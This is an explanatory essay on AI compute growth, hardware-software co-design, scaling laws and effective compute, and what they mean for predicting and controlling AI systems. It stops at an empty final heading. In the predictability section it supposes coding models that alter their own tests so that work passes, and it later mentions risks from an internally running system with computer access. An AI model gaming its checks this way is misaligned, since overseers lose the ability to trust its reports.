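# More Compute and Hardware-Software Co-Design: How Much They Add, and What They Mean for Predicting and Controlling AI Systems

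## Compute, effective compute and co-design

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants have improved quickly over the past decade, and much of the improvement has come with a rise in the computing power that developers use to build and run them. Developers have bought more chips each year. Chip designers, software engineers and model builders have also fitted their work to one another so that each chip does more useful work, a practice called hardware-software co-design. How much co-design has contributed is disputed. Chip makers credit it with gains of a thousandfold to a millionfold in ten years, while independent measures of performance per dollar show far smaller gains. The answer matters for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and for judging whether their developers can keep them under control.

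"Compute" usually means computing power, but it can also mean the chips and data centres themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers who compare models usually mean an amount of calculation, which they count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

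### Building a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a guess about what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far off each guess is and adjusts the parameters a little. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the parameters fixed.

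As a rule of thumb, a language model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, and about six for each token it trains on (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). Training takes more because working out the adjustments to the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as guessing the token. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 8 billion times 15 trillion gives 7.2×10²³ FLOP, the estimate that Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. A thousand-token answer from the model takes about 1.6×10¹³ FLOP, so training it took as much arithmetic as about 45 billion such answers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues.

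Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over every later use, but pays for inference each time the model answers a question. For years most attention went to training costs, particularly those of pre-training, the long opening stage in which the model is trained on a large part of the public internet. Two later developments have changed the balance.

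Reinforcement learning is a stage after pre-training in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. It takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate all those attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement of 48 mathematics problems per batch, 16 attempts at each, and up to about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution per attempt, so a single batch can run to 11 million tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on this stage for its model R1-Zero, which was only 3.75 per cent of the pre-training compute. But the paper also reports that OpenAI's use of reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar increase between two generations of xAI's Grok.

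The other development is long reasoning at the time of use. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token in those steps takes as much compute as a token in the answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer uses about 21 times the compute of one that writes the answer straight away. Developers accept the extra compute because it improves results on hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming.

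The share of compute that leading companies now use for reinforcement learning is not public. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that in very small models the best share rose with scale, from about 20 per cent of total compute at 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent at 680 million. These figures are suggestive, but they may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger. Even a complete count of the compute used to train a model would leave out much of the compute used in research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and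 other work.

### Four sources of gain

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the software reaches, and the running time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H800 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Denain and Wu. If the software reaches 30 per cent of that peak and the run lasts 30 days, the run uses about 7.7×10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than Patel and Singh's estimate for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

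The developer can increase this product by using more chips (or running them for longer, which has the same effect), switching to chips with a higher peak speed, or writing software that uses each chip better. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training typically reaches only 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed, which leaves plenty of room for better software. Going from 15 to 30 per cent is equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

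A fourth source of gain works differently, by lowering the number of operations that a given result requires. Better algorithms can do this, and so can better data. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, is a clear case. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute, in figures that Epoch AI cites in a newsletter post on software progress. (The 3 per cent leaves out what it cost to train the larger model in the first place.)

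Co-design covers better chips, better use of chips, and algorithms that need fewer or simpler operations. Buying more of the same chips is not co-design. Number formats show how closely the three can depend on one another. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or even 4, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Denain and Wu raise the assumed peak of the H800 by about half, to 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, when a developer trains in an 8-bit format. To reach that speed, the chip needs circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, engineers need to write kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip) that use those circuits, and the training method has to tolerate coarser rounding. The gain disappears if any one of these is missing, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between hardware and software. A plain FLOP count also leaves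 out the tradeoff between speed and precision, because it counts an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as the same amount of work.

### Why moving data often sets the pace

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and the main reason is usually memory. A chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and fetching takes much more time and energy than multiplying. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for one operation on the chip. These figures are representative of an older manufacturing process, but the gap is so wide that the exact values hardly affect the comparison.

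Engineers use the roofline model to work out which limit applies. It needs the chip's peak speed P in FLOP per second, its memory bandwidth B in bytes per second, and the arithmetic intensity I of the task, which is the number of FLOP that the task performs for each byte it fetches. The highest speed the chip can reach is then

speed = the smaller of P and B × I.

Arithmetic speed limits a task that performs many operations on each byte, while bandwidth limits one that performs few and leaves part of the arithmetic hardware idle. The crossover is the peak arithmetic rate P divided by the bandwidth B. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor with a peak of 1 trillion FLOP per second and a bandwidth of 50 billion bytes per second, which puts the crossover at 20 FLOP per byte.

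When this processor runs Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model takes up 16 billion bytes. To write one token, the processor has to read all of them, which takes 0.32 seconds, and perform about 16 billion FLOP, which takes 0.016 seconds. The intensity is 1 FLOP per byte, far below the crossover. Even if reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the processor writes about three tokens a second and its arithmetic units work 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the peak speed would not make it write any faster. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would cut the reading time to 0.08 seconds and make the model four times as fast, provided that the answers stay good enough and unpacking the numbers takes little time.

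When a model reads a prompt, the processor can handle all the tokens together and use each parameter many times after fetching it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, fetching the parameters still takes 0.32 seconds, while the arithmetic takes 16 seconds. Within a single conversation, the same model on the same chip can therefore be limited by arithmetic when reading the prompt and by memory access when writing the answer. *FengHuang* (2025) found that, in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, writing an answer required roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as reading the prompt.

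Serving many users at once helps, because each pass over the parameters then yields a token for every user. But it doesn't remove the problem, because the chip also has to store and reread a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, and the cache grows with each token. Model builders have responded by designing models that need less cache. Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 billion bytes of cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs about 0.5 billion, because groups of its internal components share cache entries. Patel and Singh regard these changes as a response to hardware more than to anything about language, which makes them a good example of co-design on the algorithm side.

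The memory limit also matters for reinforcement learning, because most of that work is generating answers. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured this at nearly 70 per cent of total training time. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips run further below their peak in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. A FLOP count will thus tend to understate how much chip time and money reinforcement learning uses.

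### The scaling law

What does extra compute buy? The standard measure of a language model's error in training is its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers who train families of models at different sizes find that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and they describe the curve with a formula, the scaling law:

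L = E + A/C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data, and A/C^α is the reducible error, the part of the loss that more compute can shrink. The formula applies when developers spend the compute well. For instance, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it only to the best model at each level of compute, however that compute was split between a larger model and more text.

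In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) explain that ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−α, where α is the scaling exponent. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29 per cent. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is about a million times for α = 0.05. The total loss falls proportionally less because it includes a floor that more compute can't reduce. If the floor is 1.7 and the reducible error starts at 1.0, the total loss falls from 2.70 to 2.59 with ten times the compute and to 2.41 with a thousand times.

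These results are very sensitive to α, and 0.05 is probably low for a formula with a floor. The figure comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve to the total loss without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviewed later work and found that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they also leave out the floor. But the floor does not shrink, so the total loss falls more slowly than the reducible part, and fitting it without a floor gives a smaller exponent. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted data from six models of different sizes with and without a floor, the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. If the same were true for compute and α were 0.10, ten times the compute would cut the reducible error by 21 per cent, a thousand times would halve it, and the case for building ever larger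 models would look much stronger.

Either way, each further reduction in loss requires multiplying the compute used so far. The formula also covers only loss. How a given fall in loss affects skill at programming or law is a separate and harder question.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers put these gains on the same scale as compute by using effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Suppose a developer's new model uses 5 times the training compute of the old one, and better software cuts the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The new model then has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute, and should perform about as well as a model built with the old methods and 15 times the old model's training compute. In the scaling law with α =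 0.05, this reduces the reducible error by about 13 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent from the extra training compute alone.

The software factor of 3 is only an illustration; Epoch AI's guess for the yearly factor is around 10, with a range from 2 to 50. The multiplication also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification.

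The same gain is easy to count twice. A faster chip, or a kernel that keeps the chip busier, lets the developer perform more operations for the same money, so the gain is already counted in training compute and should not be added to the efficiency factor. The efficiency factor should include gains from a model design that reaches the same capability with fewer operations. Co-design produces both kinds of gain, so no single term in the calculation isolates its contribution. The calculation also omits inference, even though a model given more time to reason may do better on a test while its training compute and efficiency factor are unchanged.

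### Predictability and controllability

Predictability is how well people can forecast the behaviour of a system not yet built from that of smaller or earlier ones. Controllability is how reliably developers can make a system do what they intend, keep it within its authorised scope, and correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues also include adjusting or halting a system that acts in unwanted ways in their definition of control.

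Predictability and control can each exist without the other, though people often speak as if a predictable system must be safe. Forecasters can predict a hurricane's path days ahead, but nobody can steer it. Similarly, a developer might find that its coding models sometimes alter the tests that check their work instead of fixing the program. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. Suppose the rate was 2 per cent in a small model, 4 per cent in one with ten times the compute and 6 per cent in the next, and that every remedy so far has failed. The developer can forecast a rate of about 8 per cent for the model after that. If the forecast is right, the developer will have predicted the behaviour without being able to control it.

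It is at least as common for a change to make AI systems harder to predict but no harder to control. Bengio and colleagues recall that language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though increasing the models' size had not brought gradual improvement beforehand. The jump was hard to foresee, but it did not reduce anyone's ability to restrict the models, retrain them or switch them off.

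## The case that co-design drives the gains

Most of the people who make the largest claims for co-design work for companies that sell hardware. Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of the leading AI models, and Bill Dally is its chief scientist. Both gain if customers believe that each new generation of Nvidia's machines is worth buying. But Dally has made a serious case, and he has published it in enough detail for anyone to check the arithmetic.

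Dally's argument starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of deep learning. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said that the algorithms behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s and that large collections of labelled images existed by the late 2000s, but a machine fast enough to train a large network in a reasonable time was still missing. AlexNet's builders trained it in about two weeks on two Nvidia GPUs, graphics chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Dally concludes that hardware made deep learning possible and has set its pace ever since. His first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure, because the same history shows that fast chips were of little use for deep learning until the data and algorithms were available too.

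### Where a thousandfold gain comes from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of slides for a chip-design conference, compared Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012, which could perform about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which could perform 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. Dally divided each gain into factors that multiply together.

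| Source of gain | Dally, 2023: ten years | Dally, 2024: twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | not counted | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally rounds the second product up to 5,000. Both figures amount to roughly a doubling every year. Smaller and more efficient transistors, which people usually associate with progress in chips, are one of the smallest factors. If manufacturing had not improved in those twelve years, the other factors would still have made the chip 1,600 times as fast.

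The largest factor comes from using shorter numbers, which saves more than the change in length suggests. A circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, much as a person does with digits by hand, so the work grows with the square of the length. In Dally's 2023 slides, which give figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a fifteenth as much. The 8-bit circuit also takes up about a twelfth of the area. A designer can therefore fit many more multipliers on the same chip without using more power.

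Finished chips gain less from shorter numbers than these figures for a single multiplier suggest, because a chip does much besides multiplying. The B200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so halving the length only doubles the speed. This move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for the rise from 16 to 32 in the table.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so getting acceptable results takes some care. Suppose nearly all the parameters in one part of a model lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach −0.8 or 0.8. Spreading the 16 values evenly over the whole range leaves gaps of about 0.11 between them. Spreading them between −0.2 and 0.2 reduces the gaps to about 0.03, but the chip then has to round every number outside that range to the nearest edge. The best cut-off balances the error from the gaps against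 the error from rounding the outliers, and Dally said in Singapore that it makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number.

Like 8-bit training, this works only if the chip, the software and the model all fit the format. (Whether rounding changes how a model behaves, as well as how accurate it is, is a separate question.)

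### Spending less energy on instructions

The next factor, complex instructions, reduces the energy a chip uses on work other than arithmetic. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU. The arithmetic for a 16-bit multiplication followed by an addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the chip uses about twenty times as much energy on preparation as on the calculation.

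Nvidia solved this by making each instruction do more. In 2017 it introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic for this instruction uses 110 picojoules, but the overhead is still about 30. The total energy per operation therefore falls from nearly 16 picojoules to about 1.1, a fourteenfold reduction that is close to the 12.5 in Dally's table. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions "tensor cores".

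The saving depends on neural networks spending most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A program that does something else, such as sorting a list of names, gains nothing from a matrix instruction. Nvidia's chip can still run such programs, so adding the instruction didn't make it less general, but the 12.5 figure applies only to matrix multiplication.

### The remaining factors, and what the total counts

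Manufacturing has improved chips less than the industry's process labels suggest. Between the K20X and the B200, the nominal process size fell sevenfold, from 28 nanometres to 4, but Dally regards these labels as partly made up. He says the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters more, shrank by slightly less than three times, and that manufacturing improved performance per watt by about three times.

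Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers can set many of a trained network's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy, and Nvidia's chips since 2020 can double their operations per second when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Only models prepared in this way benefit. The H100 performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on such a model and 2,000 trillion on an ordinary one.

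The last factor is more silicon. The B200 joins two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can make, so that software treats them as one chip. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally told his audience in Singapore. According to his slides, operations per unit of energy rose 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

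The total also treats a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equivalent to a 32-bit operation in 2012. Without the factor for number formats, the gain falls from 4,800 to 150. Removing sparsity and the second die as well leaves 37.5, the gain per die for an ordinary model at constant precision. Where the shorter format gives equally good answers, Dally could fairly object to the constant-precision test, because developers care about the quality of the answers and never needed 32 bits to get them. Even so, the 5,000 figure measures peak speed under favourable conditions, and independent measurements of what buyers get for their money are much lower.

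Some software gains come on top of the 5,000, because they bring a chip closer to its peak without changing the peak. Dally cites results from MLPerf, an independent set of performance tests. When the H100 was new, Nvidia had about a week to prepare its software for one round. After six more months of work, the same chips ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast, with no change to their listed specifications.

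### Earlier machines built for one kind of work

Google, like Nvidia, has designed hardware for a specific task. It built its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, to run neural networks in its own data centres, and its engineers reported in 2017 that the first version performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the general-purpose processors and GPUs of the time. That TPU used 8-bit arithmetic and a large grid of multipliers, so its gains came partly from the top two sources in Dally's table. Google also has a commercial interest in reporting such gains, since it rents out its TPUs.

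Anton, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate the movements of molecules, is an older precedent from outside AI. Its reported gain over general-purpose computers is about 500 times, though the figure depends heavily on the computer and simulation used for comparison. Dally's list of special-purpose machines includes Darwin, a processor for assembling genomes. He and two colleagues described it in 2018 and reported speed-ups of up to 15,000 times on one step of the work.

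In these cases, different teams found large gains in unrelated fields, which makes the general claim more believable. The gains vary so much because a special circuit works better for a genome-assembly step that repeats one simple calculation billions of times than for a program with many different steps. Dally warned that AI chips could become too specialised, and gave the example of DeepSeek's V3 model, which handled attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) in a way that an overly rigid chip could not have supported.

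### Seventy-two chips as one computer

Better chips account for only part of the growth in compute, even by Dally's account. He estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of ten million between 2012 and 2024. If a single chip became 5,000 times as fast, developers needed another factor of 2,000, which he says came from running many chips in parallel.

A developer can divide the work by giving each chip different training text, different layers of the model, or one strip of a large matrix. Large training runs combine all three methods. Each method requires the chips to exchange results, and they can easily spend more time waiting for one another than calculating. Nvidia therefore designs the network along with the chips. For instance, its switches add up results from different chips as the data passes through, which halves the traffic.

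Rack-scale design takes co-design furthest. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one cabinet. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 trillion bytes per second with the others, fast enough for software to treat the cabinet as one very large chip. Engineers packed the parts tightly because electrical signals at these speeds fade after a short length of cable.

Linking chips helps most when a model is writing answers, where memory usually limits speed. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each takes up 500 billion bytes, which is too much for the 192 billion bytes of memory on one B200. Even if the model fit, the chip reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so it would need about 0.06 seconds to read the parameters for each token. That limits it to 16 tokens a second for a single user. If 72 chips each hold and read a share of the model, reading the parameters takes less than a thousandth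 of a second and the limit rises to about 1,150 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower because the chips have to communicate for every token. Dally reported speeds of around 250 tokens a second per user for this generation and hoped to reach 2,500 or 5,000.

Huang claims a 50-fold inference speed-up in two years for the Grace Blackwell NVL72 over the previous generation. For the same generation of chips, Dally's 2024 slides give a gain of 30 times for inference but only 4 times for training. Between the H100 and the B200, peak speed per chip rose fivefold, with half or less of that gain coming from shorter number formats, and memory bandwidth rose about 2.4 times. Neither increase comes near 50, so most of the claimed gain has to come from connecting the chips, newer software and the choice of workload. The workload matters because an operator can serve many users slowly or a few users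 very quickly, and quick service needs far more bandwidth per token. A tightly connected rack should therefore have its largest advantage when users want fast answers from a model too big for one chip, and a much smaller advantage when a small model serves many users slowly.

This also explains why Huang objects to judging a system by how much of its peak speed it uses. At a 2026 lecture in Stanford's CS153 course, someone raised a report that xAI's computing cluster in Memphis was using only 11 per cent of its peak. According to 鉅亨網's *黃仁勳揭AI新時代藍圖*, a Taiwanese news report on the lecture, Huang answered that arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the network can each become the bottleneck at different moments, so a sensible builder buys a surplus of all of them and accepts that much of it will stand idle. He prefers to count the tokens a system produces per watt, although he accepted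 that some tokens are worth more than others. He has a good point about inference, but tokens per watt on a chosen model and operations per second on a chip are different quantities, so a 50-fold gain in one can't simply extend a series of gains in the other.

### Huang's millionfold claim

In the same lecture, Huang made his largest claim, crediting co-design with a gain of "somewhere between 100,000x and 1,000,000x" over ten years, according to a partial transcript in The AI Corner's newsletter *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*. He added that with numbers so large, the difference between the two figures "really doesn't matter".

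Huang uses "co-design" to mean designing processors, networks, switches, storage, compilers and other software together, towards a single goal. He compared it to the work of John Hennessy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped develop simpler processors in the 1980s. Hennessy designed the processor's instructions and the compiler (the program that translates a programmer's code into those instructions) as a pair. The simpler instructions let the compiler produce better code, and the pair outperformed systems in which separate teams had optimised each part. Huang argues that the same reasoning applies to a whole data centre, and that the gains at each level multiply.

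He compares this with Moore's law, the trend of chips holding ever more transistors. The newsletter gives Moore's law a gain of 10 times over the decade, and Stanford's description of the video, which Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence* reproduces, gives 100 times. Both are far below a million. Doubling every 18 months, the pace people often associate with Moore's law, gives about 100 times in ten years, while 10 times is an estimate of what the slower recent trend would have delivered.

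The gap between Dally's thousandfold figure and Huang's millionfold figure is harder to explain. Both men work for Nvidia and describe roughly the same period, yet their figures differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. 鉅亨網 explains that Huang's figure describes whole systems on some AI workloads, and no single GPU improved by that much. Better networks and software could explain part of the gap. So could using more chips, since a thousand chips, each a thousand times as fast as an older chip, could together do a million times the work of one older chip. Nvidia was already claiming a millionfold gain in 2022, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, and credited it to the combined effect of its hardware and software.

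It matters a lot whether the million-fold gain includes the number of chips. Connecting a thousand chips so that they work efficiently takes real co-design, but the customer still has to buy a thousand chips. Accounts of the lecture give no breakdown like Dally's, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better design and how much from buying more chips. The recent 50-fold gain doesn't settle the question either. If Nvidia had managed that every two years, the total gain after ten years would be over 300 million-fold, so the leap was either exceptional or specific to inference. Dally's figures are much smaller, but they are better evidence that co-design drives the gains.

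### A target of another thousandfold

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 and signed by 30 researchers, sets out a ten-year plan to make both training and running AI systems 1,000 times as efficient. Half of the signatories list only university affiliations, among them Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of deep learning. The other half list at least one company, including Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM, OpenAI and the memory maker SK Hynix. Many of the signatories work for firms that would sell the new hardware, though some of those firms compete with one another.

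The paper presents the thousandfold figure as a goal for ten years' time, not a forecast, and calls for public money, shared facilities and coordinated research to reach it. Its preferred measure is "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability or task performance per unit of energy. That is a sensible target, but it is much harder to measure than operations per watt because people would first have to agree on how to score capability.

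Chen and colleagues first propose reducing the energy used to move data, either by stacking memory and processors in layers or by performing calculations inside the memory itself. The saving could be large, since by the figures in Dally's 2023 slides, reading a number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes less than a hundredth of the energy of reading it from separate memory chips. The plan also includes optical links between chips, models designed to need less calculation and memory, and AI tools that help engineers design chips faster. Faster design would help because AI methods change within months, while a new chip takes years.

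New sources of gain are needed because the old ones are running out. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, so only two halvings remain before they reach a single bit. Dally estimates that instruction overhead on current GPUs is down to about 11 per cent, so removing it completely would save little more than a tenth of the energy. The factors of 32 and 12.5 that together explain most of the past gain can't be repeated.

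Dally is still optimistic, but in his 2024 slides he expects most of the further improvement to come from models rather than hardware. He suggests another 10 times from hardware and 10 to 100 times from more efficient and specialised models. An Nvidia test chip provides some evidence for the hardware figure. It performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100, but with 4-bit numbers and at a very low voltage. For models, Dally cites Minitron, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by shrinking and distilling a larger one. It scored higher than Llama 3 8B on all four tests shown, after training on 0.4 trillion tokens compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. As with DistilBERT, this comparison leaves out the training of the larger model. Multiplying Dally's estimates gives 100 to 1,000 times, so the target in *AI+HW 2035* is at the very top of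 his range, and most of it would depend on the models.

Chen and colleagues also disagree with Huang about the past. They describe co-design as far from mainstream among AI researchers and hardware engineers, and complain that current algorithms are suited to older hardware. If they are right, either Nvidia is a rare exception or much of what it calls co-design is quickly adapting chips to models that others had already built.

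### What Huang concludes about behaviour

Huang draws a conclusion about safety from the same engineering record. "It is not true that we have no idea how these systems work," he told the Stanford students, according to The AI Corner's transcription. He also said that AI will not "in some nanosecond become infinitely powerful" and take over the world, and called such stories made up. 鉅亨網 adds that he did not deny that AI carries risks, but objected to treating it as an unpredictable "singularity" or comparing GPUs with nuclear weapons.

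Each gain in Dally's table took years of design, and each new machine needs factories, power and cooling. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. A system that depends on such hardware can't instantly increase its own computing power without limit. But few worries about AI depend on such an extreme jump. A system could become hard to control over several years of ordinary progress, and a software change could bring a large improvement on existing chips.

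The claim that people understand these systems is more ambiguous. Engineers know exactly how a tensor core multiplies two matrices and how training adjusts a model's parameters, but that doesn't mean they can predict what a trillion-parameter model will do on an unfamiliar task. Huang's own case for open models seems to recognise this. According to Video Highlight, he argued that researchers need to be able to examine a model's workings to find threats and defend against them. They would have less need to do this if the workings were already clear.

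Huang went further in September 2026, putting the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero only weeks after he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). At a technology conference that month he also defended recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes his reasoning that a company can use such methods internally but has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it, so the normal controls of engineering still apply. Such testing can catch faults before they reach customers, but it does nothing about the risks from a system that is already running inside the company, with access to its computers, during the tests.

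## The case that more chips, better algorithms and better data matter more

Even by Dally's figures, faster chips explain only part of the growth in compute, because developers also ran far more chips at once. Two rival explanations give co-design an even smaller role. One is that AI improved mainly because developers spent far more money on chips. The other is that better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less computation on any hardware.

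### More chips and longer runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The 90 per cent confidence interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines the machines behind this growth, using public data on about 500 computing clusters that operated between 2019 and early 2025. The speed of the largest clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips in a leading cluster and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so each accounted for half of the increase. In January 2019 the leading cluster was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed. Companies don't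 publish everything they build, and the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but they include about half of the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs.

Training compute grows 5-fold a year, but clusters grow only 2.5-fold. Longer training runs explain part of the difference. Their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which brings the total to 3.5-fold. Some developers have also spread a single run over several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Others have moved to 8-bit arithmetic, which Pilz and colleagues' figures leave out because they are based on 16-bit performance.

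These growth rates give a rough idea of how much of the growth came from better chips. Training compute that grows 5 times a year increases by a factor of about 3,100 over five years. Each chip improved 1.6 times a year, which accounts for a factor of about 10, and everything else accounts for a factor of about 300. Training costs rose 3.5 times a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending, while compute per dollar grew only about 1.4 times a year.

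### The scaling hypothesis

Developers were willing to spend so much because of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep becoming more capable as developers make them larger and train them on more varied data with more compute, even if the basic design stays the same. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a classic statement of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

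GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI used a design that was already two years old and trained the model only to predict the next piece of text. The loss kept falling along the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had drawn from much smaller models, though many researchers had expected the returns to fall off at that size. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

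Gwern argues that a network learns the easy shortcuts first. A small network can reduce its error by memorising some of the sums in its training data. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and parameters, a network that has learned to add will predict the text better than one that stores answers. On this view, general abilities appear because they are the most efficient way to keep reducing the error.

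The scaling hypothesis made large training runs look like a reasonable investment. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, so a large company could afford a run that cost a hundred times as much, and it could use the scaling curve to predict roughly what the model's loss would be. Gwern acknowledged that the hypothesis was hard to prove in advance and that nobody knew what each reduction in loss would add in practical ability.

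Rising budgets show only that developers believed the hypothesis. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using test results for about 7,000 versions of language models. For each of six tests, it estimates the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not beat. This ceiling rises with compute along an S-shaped curve. On four of the tests, the curve that fitted one period's models also fitted the next period's, which suggests that newer methods had done little to raise the ceiling for a given amount of compute. In mathematics, however, it kept rising.

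This is good evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't rule out fast software progress. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used only open models, and its later periods were three months long. If software improved tenfold each year, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.8 over three months, which could easily be missed among thousands of uneven results.

### Estimating software progress

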